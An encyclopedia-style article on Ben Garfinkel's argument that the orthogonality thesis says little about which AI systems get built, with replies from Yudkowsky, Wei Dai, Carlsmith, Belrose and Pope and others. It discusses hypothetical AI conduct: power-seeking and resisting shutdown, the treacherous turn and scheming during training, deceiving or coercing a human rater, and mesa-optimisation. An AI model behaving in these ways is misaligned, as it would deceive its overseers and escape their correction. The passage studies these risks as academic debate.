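# Ben Garfinkel's argument that the orthogonality thesis says little about actual AI risk

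## The orthogonality thesis and its place in the classic argument

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and used it as a premise in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which argued that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, had already made much the same argument in essays. Between 2018 and 2020, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, accepted the thesis but denied that it implies much about the systems developers will actually build. He objected to this one step in the reasoning and still thought work on AI safety was worthwhile.

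### What the thesis claims

Bostrom compared intelligence and final goals to two axes at right angles (hence "orthogonal"), with a possible agent at almost every point on the graph. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and this skill does not determine an agent's goals. A system could be superhumanly intelligent and still have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or of making as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip maximiser became the standard example. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces it to a paper Bostrom published in 2003.

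In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, Yudkowsky explains why a paperclip maximiser is possible. Suppose aliens offered humanity a fortune for every paperclip. People would then want to know how many paperclips a given plan would produce, and which plan would produce a great many. These are factual questions, and neither poses any special intellectual difficulty. People would keep eating and do whatever science helped, in order to make paperclips. A machine that worked through the same questions and acted on the answers without being paid would be a paperclip maximiser, and it need not be any worse at reasoning than the people.

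The thesis was meant to answer the objection that a machine so intelligent would surely know better than to act immorally. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, defended the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*, where he called this view "a surprisingly common one" and gave examples. One author had built on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of other agents or contradict itself. Another held that any AI will drift towards certain moralities, given mild starting conditions.

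Bostrom's reply allows that there may be objective moral facts, and that anyone who fully grasped them would act on them. A system might still plan superbly without the faculty needed to grasp them. He borrowed an example from Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he need not be any worse at getting what he wants, and that ability is what matters for predicting what a powerful machine would do.

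The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon grant the thesis for planning skill but argue that a machine able to threaten humanity would need a richer, general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on its own goals and revise them. They think such a machine might not keep an arbitrary goal. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini reply that some people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their goals in this way. Garfinkel's objection differs because he grants that the thesis is true.

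Armstrong conceded that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less intelligent will not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that had it. He therefore defended a narrower thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is not unworkably complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He argued that anyone who denies this must believe there is some goal for which a human society could not design an efficient algorithm, even with a million years, huge resources and every motive to succeed. For the AIs that people could actually build, he argued only for the weaker claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on their possible final goals.

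Yudkowsky draws a different line, between a weak form and a strong one. On the weak form, since making paperclips is a tractable problem, an agent that optimises for paperclips exists somewhere in the space of possible designs. On the strong form, that agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything. Take any rule *U* that scores outcomes. An agent that wants high scores on *U* has to work out which policies lead to high scores on *U*, and the strong form is the claim that it faces no further difficulty beyond that one. (So "strong" here has nothing to do with "likely". It means that a strange goal carries no hidden cost in intelligence.)

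Both are existence claims, so a single instance is enough to make either one true. One argument on the Arbital page shows how easy this condition is to meet. If a description of a mind runs to a million bits, there are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible descriptions, and therefore that many chances for the statement "some mind has property P" to be true. Yudkowsky admits that this argument works for any property. He also notes that the thesis does not cover every way of constructing an agent. AIXI-tl, a theoretical design, can only optimize functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and would be hard to adapt to the goal of making diamonds.

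Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Armstrong all acknowledged limits to the thesis. Yudkowsky wrote that it "says nothing about whether a human AI researcher on Earth would want" to build a paperclip maximiser or a nice AI. He valued it because it supports two practical propositions, that people can build a nice AI and that, if they try and fail, the AI will not decide to be nice of its own accord. Bostrom explained in a footnote that he was asserting logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal might be far from easy in practice. Armstrong went furthest, pointing out that the first advanced AIs will come from a specific team with specific methods and purposes, and that those methods will probably aim at a narrow target in the space of goals. He concluded that, for the people building AI, the relevance of the thesis is "mainly limited to a warning" that intelligence alone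 does not guarantee good goals.

### The classic argument

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*) finds the whole argument in a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky and reads *Superintelligence* as a book-length elaboration of the argument. Garfinkel (2018, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*) retold its usual illustration, in which the owner of a paperclip factory finds a superintelligent AI on the doorstep, with a slot for a goal. The owner writes "maximize paperclip production" and feeds it in. The system works out that the best method is to take over the world's resources and turn them into paperclips, and by then it is too capable for anyone to stop.

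Written out, the reasoning has four premises.

1. Sudden emergence: within a short time, a single AI system becomes far more capable than any other system and any human.
2. Orthogonality: that system could have almost any final goal, however intelligent it is.
3. Instrumental convergence: most final goals, pursued effectively enough, give a system reason to seek power and resources and to avoid shutdown.
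4. The difficulty of specifying human values: people cannot easily state what they want in such a way that a system pursuing the statement to the letter will do what they meant.

From these the classic authors concluded that the first superintelligent system could easily have a goal at odds with human survival, and the means to achieve it. (A seminar handout hosted by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructs the book's case for catastrophe from counterparts of the first three premises alone, and takes up the design of a system's values afterwards, as part of the problem of control.)

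Sudden emergence matters because it affects whose goals prevail. Bostrom argued in the book that a fast rise would probably give one project a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to shape the future without anyone else's consent. If many systems of similar strength developed together, a system with a bad goal would meet resistance from the others.

The case for instrumental convergence starts from the observation that some things are useful whatever an agent's goal is. Bostrom listed five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. A system whose only goal is to compute digits of pi would have reason to acquire more hardware and to prevent people from switching it off, even if it had no hostility towards them. Modest goals do not obviously remove these incentives. A system whose goal is to make 32 paperclips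 could gather resources forever to keep checking its count, as long as checking didn't interfere with anything else it valued. Bostrom qualified the argument, noting that acquiring more resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that has capable rivals or no easy way to expand.

Critics have disputed individual subgoals on the list. Bales and colleagues report Peter Salib's argument that an AI might avoid improving itself because it could not be sure of controlling its improved successor's goals. Dmitri Gallow examined several of the proposed subgoals and found support for only some of them.

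The fourth premise rules out an obvious solution, which is to give the system a good goal. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered some candidates. A system told to make people smile may paralyse their facial muscles into permanent grins, and one told to make them happy may put electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Bostrom agreed that a superintelligence might well understand that nobody meant this, but argued that its goal would still be the one in the code, and that it would use its understanding of what the programmers meant only as a means to that goal. The argument needs the orthogonality thesis here, because without it one could hope that understanding would bring the right motives with it.

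### Possibility and likelihood

These premises are of different kinds. Sudden emergence is a forecast, so anyone who relies on it needs to give reasons for expecting AI to develop that way. Orthogonality is a claim about what kinds of systems can exist. Instrumental convergence is the conditional claim that a system has reason to seek power if its final goal falls within a certain wide range. It leaves open whether real systems will have such goals. The difficulty of specifying values, like sudden emergence, bears on likelihood, because the harder values are to specify, the more often developers will get them wrong.

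In both the article and chapter 8 of the book, Bostrom concluded from orthogonality only that "we cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share the values people associate with wisdom. Others have stated the inference more strongly. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft philosophy paper critical of Bostrom's argument, presents orthogonality as a reason to think a superintelligent AI "unlikely to have desires like ours". That goes well beyond saying that such desires are not guaranteed, and the thesis alone does not imply it.

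Bostrom also made a separate claim about likelihood. In the 2012 article, he wrote that it would be easier to create an AI with a goal like counting sand or computing pi than one with human-like values, though in the conclusion he wrote more cautiously that it was "probably technically easier". In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* (2014), he dropped the qualifier and wrote "technically a lot easier". He inferred that, unless someone made a special effort, the first superintelligence might have "some such random or reductionistic final goal".

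The book's reason is that a programmer can easily write code that counts how many digits of pi a machine has stored, but nobody knows how to write code that measures human flourishing or global justice. A programmer in a hurry to get the AI working would therefore tend to pick the meaningless goal. Bostrom added that such a goal is also easier for an AI to *learn*, but the pi example only supports the claim that it is easier to code. So the argument depends on a person writing down the machine's goal and installing it.

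Much of modern AI development works differently. In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that scores the system's behaviour, and training adjusts the system over many attempts so that it does more of what scores well. The system finds its own way of scoring highly. Any goals it ends up with come from that process and may or may not match the rule.

Bostrom's 2012 article does take developers into account, in the first of its three ways to predict what a superintelligence would want. If developers can reliably install the goal they choose, it helps to know who they are and what they want. Second, an AI copied from a human brain might inherit human motives. If neither method works, one can reason from instrumental convergence, which requires hardly any knowledge of the final goal. The rest of the article is about this third method.

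### Garfinkel and where he made his case

From 2018 to 2020 Garfinkel worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where Bostrom and Armstrong had written their papers, so he was criticising the work of colleagues. He studied AI governance and the long-term case for making AI a priority there. He told his first audience to take his more technical doubts "with a grain of salt" because he was not a technical researcher.

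Garfinkel was speaking at EA Global in London in 2018, a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. He told the audience that the published arguments for an AI catastrophe were not decisive and that few people had criticised them in any detail. He also described himself as "fairly optimistic" about AI safety and governance as areas to work in. He estimated that fewer than a hundred people were working on such problems with the very long term in view, and he ranked the field well above most others.

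Garfinkel gave the fuller version in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), a long interview for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, published on 9 July 2020. A set of slides covers much of the same ground. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a question thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, he mentioned that he had recorded the interview about a year before its release. The podcast therefore gives his views as of roughly mid-2019, and the thread gives his answers to listeners a year later.

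## Garfinkel's argument that possibility does not predict what gets built

In the 2018 talk, Garfinkel said that the paperclip story was hard to match to machine learning. In the story, a system becomes generally capable and then receives a goal. Machine learning researchers, loosely speaking, first specify a goal or some means of giving feedback, and the system then becomes more capable under that feedback. Garfinkel did not name the orthogonality thesis in the talk, and nobody raised it in the questions afterwards.

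He also questioned the idea that human preferences are too subtle to convey to a machine. Engineers cannot write down precisely what distinguishes one face from another, or how to fly a helicopter, yet they have trained systems to do both. So the fact that nobody can state human preferences exactly does not show that a machine could not learn to act on them. (In both examples, though, people can easily check the results. It is less clear that they could check the plans of a system far more capable than they are.)

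On the podcast, Garfinkel defended the orthogonality thesis and then disputed what people infer from it. He told Lempel and colleagues that people who talk about orthogonality sometimes picture engineers making AI systems smarter and smarter while others work separately on what goals to give them. In this picture, if extremely intelligent systems arrive before anyone has learned how to give them the right goals, they may get the wrong ones, and disaster may follow. Garfinkel said he mostly disagreed with this picture.

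He stated this most clearly in a later comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that he did not think either the orthogonality thesis or the instrumental convergence thesis was incorrect as traditionally formulated. He thought they were "not nearly sufficient to establish a high level of risk", although many presentations had seemed to treat them as nearly sufficient. He added that he might not have stressed this enough in the podcast and the slides.

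### The aeroplane windows

A counting argument is an inference from "most possible designs have property P" to "the design we build will probably have P". In the case of AI, the premises are that almost any goal is possible and that most goals give a reason to seek power, and the conclusion is that the system people actually build will probably seek power.

In the part of the podcast on instrumental convergence, Garfinkel replied that the same reasoning fails for ordinary technology. Most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, since only one combination of open and closed windows has them all closed, but predicting that manufacturers will build planes with open windows would be a mistake. Similarly, most possible cars have no working steering wheel within the driver's reach, and most possible buildings have giant holes in the floor.

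Another of Garfinkel's examples, from evolution, is closer to the case of AI because it concerns goals. Most of the preferences a person could have about how the matter in a room is arranged would require tearing up all the objects and putting the pieces in very specific places, since there are far more ways for things to be scattered than intact. Yet evolution did not give people such preferences.

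Garfinkel accepted that counting possible designs may have some predictive power. But a forecaster also has to consider how the technology will be developed, and whether that process favours benign designs strongly enough to outweigh their small number.

The point can be put as a sum. The probability that developers build a harmful system is the probability that the real development process yields each harmful design, added up over all the harmful designs:

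P(harm) = Σ P(*d*), over every harmful design *d*

The orthogonality thesis implies that the sum includes harmful designs, but it doesn't imply anything about how large any of the terms are. A counting argument supplies the sizes by treating every design as about equally likely, which is a substantial assumption about developers and their methods.

The figures below, which are illustrative and not Garfinkel's own, show how much depends on that assumption. A plane with ten windows has 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible settings, and 1,023 of them leave at least one window open. If every setting were equally likely, the plane would have an open window 99.9% of the time. Now suppose the all-closed setting is 1,000 times as likely as each of the others. The probability that all the windows are closed is then 1,000 / (1,000 + 1,023), or about 49%. If it is 100,000 times as likely, the probability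 is about 99%.

The number of designs still matters here. With twenty windows there are more than a million settings, and the same preference of 100,000 to 1 yields a fully closed plane only about 9% of the time. But a factory doesn't choose among whole settings. If workers check each window separately and leave each one open one time in a thousand, all ten are closed 99% of the time and all twenty 98% of the time, so the number of possible designs hardly affects the result. A count of designs is therefore not enough to predict what gets built without some knowledge of how the process works.

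The process could also favour harmful designs. On the forum, a questioner named Elliot pointed out that a system willing to amass power and kill for its goal is by definition more powerful than one that refuses to. If many groups are competing to build advanced AI, the group whose system lacks such limits might win. This is a better kind of argument than counting possible designs, because it gives a reason to expect one sort of design over another. For it to hold, competition among developers would have to outweigh their wish for a system they can use safely.

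Garfinkel did not dispute the instrumental convergence thesis itself, but others have since done so. For example, Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that none of the leading defences of the thesis establishes a version strong enough to support the argument for catastrophe.

### How goals and capabilities form

In his slides, Garfinkel calls the assumption behind the deadline picture the "process orthogonality thesis". This is the claim that giving a system capabilities and giving it goals are separate processes, and he rejects it. The ordinary orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals can exist, while the process version is about how developers arrive at a combination. One can therefore accept that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is possible and still deny that anyone would first make a system intelligent and then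 give it the goal of making paperclips.

In reply to a commenter, Garfinkel explained that an agent has the goal of doing X if it is sometimes useful to think of it as "trying to do X". Developers or evolution produce an agent through a long series of changes, such as edits to code, a learning algorithm's updates to how the agent acts, and genetic mutations. If the process orthogonality thesis were true, one could sort these changes fairly cleanly into those that affect goals and those that affect capabilities. He thinks a single change very often affects both, and that nobody can draw a clean line between "capability genes" and "goal genes". This is the view called entanglement here, that a system's goals and capabilities usually take shape together during development.

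The slides list four cases, including a thermostat, OpenAI Five and the human brain. The thermostat is the simplest. The mechanism that enables it to hold a room at a set temperature also makes it useful to describe it as trying to do so, and engineers don't build the capability first and add the goal later. OpenAI Five learned both to play the video game Dota 2 well and to try to win through the same reinforcement learning. The human brain acquired its abilities and its motives through the same process of evolution.

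The fourth case is more doubtful. It is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The commenter argued that most of the progress behind it was general progress in computing, and that the evaluation function, which rates chess positions, came later. That sounds like someone added a goal to an existing capability. The commenter also mentioned DeepMind's Atari work, in which general learning methods succeeded at many different games.

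Garfinkel conceded part of this. He would not be surprised if someone could put a minus sign somewhere in Deep Blue's code and get a program that seemed to be trying to lose. It would probably be worse at losing than Deep Blue was at winning, but it might still be pretty capable. He also agreed that some work, such as improving hardware, helps with systems of every kind. But he claimed that when someone trains a new agent, its goals and capabilities still take shape together.

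The concession matters because a chess program with its sign flipped is a small version of what the classic authors feared, a competent system that pursues the opposite of what its makers wanted. It shows that a system can be competent without having the goals its makers intended, at least in a program that people wrote by hand, but not that this happens often. Garfinkel had said only that competence and the intended goals *usually* form together.

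The commenter then argued that Deep Blue has one final goal, to win, and a reinforcement learner has one, to maximise its score. Neither goal changes as the system improves, so only the instrumental goals are entangled with capability. Garfinkel answered that the line between final and instrumental goals is fuzzy in practice. He doubted that questions such as which of his cat's goals are intrinsic have definite answers. In his view, evolution and engineering select for behaviour, and people then summarise that behaviour loosely in terms of goals and capabilities. He thought this outlook probably contributed to his relative optimism about AI alignment.

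If the notion of a final goal is as loose as this answer suggests, then the orthogonality thesis, which is about final goals, is also less exact than its defenders make it sound. But the commenter's example is questionable too, because an agent trained on a score doesn't necessarily have the score as its goal.

### The dust-minimising robot

Garfinkel thinks entanglement is good for safety because it gives developers a chance to notice a system's goals going wrong while the system is still weak. In his example, a developer trains a house-cleaning robot in simulation with a hand-coded reward function that counts only dust. The developer may not foresee the problem but will quickly discover it during training, probably before the simulated robot learns to operate door knobs and long before it learns how to take over the world.

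For many other jobs, developers would see the problem before training began. Nobody can write a formula that captures everything people want from a city, so a developer who wants an automated city planner has to find a way for the system to learn what people prefer. Garfinkel concluded that sane developers will not build and deploy such systems until they have worked out alignment techniques to some degree. The research that makes the product useful also makes it safer, which is part of what he meant by writing that capabilities research and alignment research are "mushed up".

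The difficult cases lie between obvious failure and real success. A dust minimiser is too plainly bad for anyone to use, but a system trained with a better, still flawed technique might look good enough to use and then do serious harm. Entanglement keeps developers from using such a system only if they can recognise the flaw in its behaviour.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had long written about AI risk, told Garfinkel on the forum that the case for entanglement was not very persuasive. To him, GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI released in 2020, seemed to better fit the picture of separate projects, in which people build a capable system and then work out what it should aim at. Garfinkel replied that, insofar as GPT-3 has a goal, it is to write the kind of text people might expect to find online, and that the same training gave it this goal and made it good at achieving it. To make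 a version that wrote better novels than people do, developers would have to change both its abilities and its goal. They would probably also need a new alignment technique, since nobody can hand-code a measure of how good a novel is.

Wei Dai also accepted entanglement for the sake of argument and concluded that it could be worse. If goals and capabilities are separate, disaster happens only if people cannot work out the right goals in time. If they are entangled, people might know which goals they want and still be unable to install them, because the available methods can only produce capable systems with other goals. People would then face a deadline again, because although they could decline to build such systems, it may be hard for all of humanity to hold back from something it knows how to do.

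Garfinkel agreed and admitted that the podcast had covered the issue only cursorily. He was not too worried, because he expected developers to have moved beyond hand-coded reward functions by the time they could build a broadly superintelligent agent. Many useful applications depend on better methods, so developers have a very strong incentive to find them. One such method is reward modelling, in which a system learns from people's judgements what counts as good behaviour. If progress is gradual enough, he found it hard to imagine that anyone could build a world-destroying paperclip maximiser before developers could make at least pretty good use of reward modelling. If he was wrong, he thought the danger of using a hand-coded reward would be obvious, and since people do not normally want to destroy themselves, there would not be much of a coordination problem.

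He then thought of two ways humanity might still go extinct because it had not moved beyond hand-coded rewards in time. First, states might build paperclip maximisers as doomsday machines to deter attack. He thought this unlikely, partly because a state that used one might be less likely to survive than if it had used nuclear weapons, and partly because it would be hard to convince an enemy that the threat was real. Second, the technology might spread until a group that wanted to destroy the world obtained it. He noted that very few people want to destroy the world, that the systems would probably be expensive at first, and that states would have unusually strong reasons to keep them from such groups.

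These replies are strongest when everyone can see the danger. Wei Dai's worry is more serious if the best available technique produces a system that has the wrong goals but looks fine.

### Gradual progress and the treacherous turn

Garfinkel thinks people would notice such a problem mainly because he expects AI to progress gradually. He described to Lempel and colleagues a world in which AI systems take on more human tasks each year and individual systems slowly become more general. By the time one system can do everything a person can, people will already have lived with many systems that outperform them in particular areas. Any basic difficulty in making AI behave as intended should have shown up by then, in failures that did not destroy the world. He compared this to climate change. People are not handling it well enough, but they are much better off knowing roughly what is coming than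 if they woke up one day to a different climate.

On the forum, Garfinkel added that in a gradual scenario no single training run decides everything. Developers would carry out countless runs over several years, on many kinds of systems of intermediate ability, and each run would be a chance to notice problems with a technique. He values gradual progress mainly because it lets developers learn by trial and error. He did not expect many badly misaligned systems to keep one another in check, just as endangered gorillas shouldn't count on warring human communities to balance each other out.

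Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* how trial and error could fail. In a "treacherous turn", a system behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it or switch it off, and acts on its real goals once it is too strong to stop. Good behaviour during training would then be poor evidence of good goals. Elliot asked Garfinkel whether a system might seem aligned throughout training and be revealed as misaligned only after it had become extremely powerful. Elliot also observed that no training environment can reproduce being the most powerful agent on earth.

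Garfinkel answered that if a training technique tends to produce deceptive systems, he would expect people to notice early attempts at deception that fail or do no great damage. Some systems would presumably try to deceive people before they were good at it, and if progress were gradual, there would be many such systems to catch. He acknowledged that this intuition was closely tied to his expectation of continuous progress, and that a sudden jump would presumably raise the risk. He called sudden emergence one of the biggest cruxes in the whole debate.

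The answer also depends on what developers do when they catch a system deceiving them. An early failure is useful if they conclude that the technique is faulty and look for a better one. But if they just train the system until they stop catching it, they may have taught it to deceive more skilfully.

### Two conditions for disaster

Garfinkel granted that people might still accidentally create an AI that kills everyone. He thought this would require both that training with apparently promising alignment techniques kept producing systems that would kill everyone, and that people failed to notice the training had serious problems until they had made such a system.

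He was sceptical of both. He wrote that a method that learns from human preferences would have to be "really terrible" to result in something on the order of mass murder. He added that arguments about mesa-optimisation, the hypothesis that training can produce a system with a goal of its own, may count against this intuition. He also doubted that people would fail to notice, for the reasons he had given about gradual progress.

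The difficulty of alignment and the risk of catastrophe are therefore separate questions. Suppose that by some future year nobody knows how to make a safe automated engineer or city planner. People might build dangerous ones without realising it, or they might see that the technique does not work and decide not to build them. Garfinkel accepted that harder alignment means more risk, but he thought the risk of an accident could be low even if alignment were very hard.

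When asked in the 2020 thread, Garfinkel put the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at 0.1% to 1%. This covered AI catastrophes of every kind, including deliberate misuse. His impression was that this was towards the low end for people who work on AI safety and governance with a long-term focus. A reader who kept a database of such estimates replied that it was the second lowest in it. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, had put the risk at about 10% in his book *The Precipice*.

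Another reader recalled from the podcast that Garfinkel's own estimate had fallen by an order of magnitude. The reader proposed a rule of thumb of about 10% for someone who accepts the classic arguments and about 1% for someone who rejects them but still expects AI to become very powerful. Garfinkel found the numbers "pretty reasonable", though he thought someone fully convinced by the classic arguments might have reason to go substantially higher than 10%. He considered his own range more than high enough to justify "a lot of work and concern".

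## How the case for risk was defended and restated

### Whether the classic texts make the argument

Søren Elverlin responded to the podcast in two recorded talks to the AISafety.com Reading Group, which discusses writing on AI risk. He said that some of the arguments Garfinkel criticised appear in neither *Superintelligence* nor the published debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI would advance. He also thought an interview was a poor way to criticise texts, because listeners often cannot tell which passage the speaker means. Howie Lempel, who had interviewed Garfinkel, directed Elverlin to some written versions, but warned that the one covering most of the arguments was a set of slides and might have the same problem.

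Elverlin has a point about orthogonality, since the classic authors offered the thesis as a claim about possibility, and Bostrom argued separately for his forecast that simple goals would be easier to give an AI. Garfinkel mostly objected to what people concluded from the thesis.

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum collected some of those conclusions and charged that advocates defend the modest claim about possibility, then proceed as if they had shown something stronger. The stronger claim is sometimes that AI has a substantial chance of being unfriendly, and sometimes that intelligence and goals are statistically unrelated, so that a safe system would be a fluke. The name adds to the confusion, because many statisticians understand "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". One paper on food supplies after a global catastrophe cites Bostrom's article for the statement that a superintelligence's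 goals are "essentially arbitrary". The philosopher William MacAskill, describing the scenario in *Superintelligence*, wrote that the system's aims would "almost certainly" differ from humanity's, though he may have been summarising the whole book rather than this one thesis.

The writer also ran two small polls. In the first, 14 of 16 people answered that the thesis implies no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. Some of them may have taken "no relationship" to mean only that neither strictly implies the other, which is close to what Bostrom meant. In the second, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility, but an early commenter had already said that the statistical reading was clearly false. The writer guessed that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists familiar with the thesis misread it, and polls this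 small can't narrow that range. The paper on food supplies is better evidence that people made the inference, so Garfinkel could be right about some readers of the books even if Elverlin is right about the books themselves.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Sammy Martin, another participant in the forum discussions, thought the classic premises were correct as abstract arguments but that people had applied them too literally. For example, the general argument that sufficiently capable AI would greatly speed up progress becomes, when taken too literally, a prediction that one particular machine will leap ahead of everything else. Martin considered orthogonality essential to any argument for AI risk, but said that one also has to show that orthogonality applies to the way developers build AI. He compared the classic arguments to the early stage of a scientific field, when researchers have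 a vague picture and have yet to fill in the details.

Garfinkel agreed that the old arguments had an intuitive core. If people create systems more powerful than themselves, and the systems' goals diverge from theirs, people will be unable to stop them, and subtle divergences might be hard to rule out. He expected to keep finding this somewhat compelling even if the newer arguments had major problems. But he would not extend Martin's defence to sudden emergence. Yudkowsky and Hanson both expected economic growth to become much faster, but disagreed about how sudden and localised the change would be. If it is gradual and widespread, one of the premises of the classic arguments is false, which is a more serious flaw than incompleteness.

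Garfinkel and Martin largely agree about orthogonality itself. Martin, who defends the case for risk, accepts that the thesis cannot support a forecast without further premises about how AI gets built. They differ mainly over whether the classic authors made a mistake or gave a rough first version of the argument.

### The small target

Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety, put the burden of proof on the optimists. He argued that the goals compatible with human survival are a tiny part of an enormous space, and asked why anyone should expect developers to land in that part unless they have a specific reason to think so.

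Garfinkel's aeroplane-window analogy suggests that developers' aims and methods are a reason to expect actual AI systems to differ from most possible ones. Whether that reason is strong enough depends on how training works.

This question came up again after Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on "schemers", AI systems that behave well in training to gain power later. He considered the argument that a system that honestly wants what its trainers reward needs a fairly specific goal, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still behave well. It would follow that, other things equal, training should be expected to produce a schemer, because more of the possible goals lead to scheming.

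Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody about a neural network learning to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999<sup>100,000,000</sup> ways to assign an answer to every pair. A training set of 992 problems fixes the answers to only 992 pairs, which leaves 19,999<sup>99,999,008</sup> assignments that fit the training data. Nearly all of these give wrong answers to nearly all the other pairs. By the logic of counting, the network should memorise its examples and fail on new ones. In practice, networks trained on this problem do learn to add new pairs.

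Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained such hopeless networks, which were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on anything else. These networks often lay close to the good ones, yet ordinary training produced only the good ones. Belrose and Pope fault the assumption that all outcomes are equally likely, and put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

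Several people replied that the parody works only against a crude way of counting. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, argued for counting the settings of a network's internal parameters instead. Far more settings correspond to simple rules than to complicated ones, so this kind of count correctly predicts that networks will learn to add. But it doesn't guarantee that people would like the simplest goal.

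Another commenter argued that good test results are much weaker evidence against scheming than against memorising. A network that has memorised its examples gives wrong answers to new sums, so a test exposes it, but a capable schemer gives right answers throughout training, whatever its goal, because doing so helps it achieve that goal later. The commenter granted that counting would be negligible evidence if there were other reasons to rule out systems capable of such scheming.

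A sceptic in the same discussion asked what counting adds when the possibilities, unlike lottery tickets, are not equally likely. Carlsmith preferred a looser version of the argument. He held that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. He admitted that this version was "not especially principled".

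People still use the argument in that looser form. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) defines it with that qualification, so the inference holds only where there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. In the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also argue from the many ways of performing well in training. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that their case rests on an analogy with evolution and offers no theory that data could refute.

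### Claims about what training does

Other arguments for risk start from how AI systems are trained. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano noted that machine learning is good at improving whatever people can measure. Reported crimes are easier to measure than actual crimes, and reported satisfaction is easier to measure than how well people live. As systems get better at raising the measured numbers, the gap between those numbers and what people care about matters more, and people could gradually lose the ability to steer society without any single disaster. Christiano added that training might also produce systems that seek influence, since such systems have a reason to score well.

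This is a problem for Garfinkel's hope that developers will replace hand-coded reward functions with reward modelling, because a person's rating is also a measurement. In a 2022 talk, Carlsmith imagined a system trained to get ten out of ten from a human judge. While the system is weak, a high rating is a decent sign that it did something good. A much more capable system might get the rating by deceiving the judge, changing the judge's preferences or, in the extreme case, seizing the judge's arm to press the button.

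Mesa-optimisation raises a different problem, which would remain even if the score were perfect. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes how a trained system might come to search through possible plans for ones that serve an objective represented inside it. Training selects the system for its behaviour, so an inner objective that produces the right behaviour in training can survive and then produce different behaviour in new circumstances. The usual analogy is with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced humans who want food, sex and status, and who use contraception.

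Belrose and Pope doubt that an inner objective would matter so much. They imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for many plans for an operation and picks the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Searching through more plans would not make it blackmail the hospital's managers. It would more likely find plans that exploit quirks of the rating program, such as cleaning the operating theatre for ever and never operating. (That would still be a bad planner, but people would notice.)

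Richard Ngo rebuilt the wider case for risk in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), comparing advanced AI to a second species more intelligent than humans. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith called Ngo's analysis probably the closest to his own. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science or strategy, that make plans to pursue objectives, and that understand what they would gain from power over people. He divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070, each assuming the earlier ones were true, and gave each a probability. Garfinkel gave his own probabilities for the premises when he reviewed the report.

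| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Garfinkel, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 30% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 15% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 50% |
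| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 30% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% |
| All six | about 5% | about 0.4% |

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The orthogonality thesis is not one of Carlsmith's six premises. The third premise depends on something like it, since a capable system with bad objectives has to be possible, but it also compares how hard good and bad systems are to build, which the thesis does not. The ratio between Carlsmith's and Garfinkel's probability estimates is largest for this premise, at nearly three.

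### Changing reasons for the same conclusion

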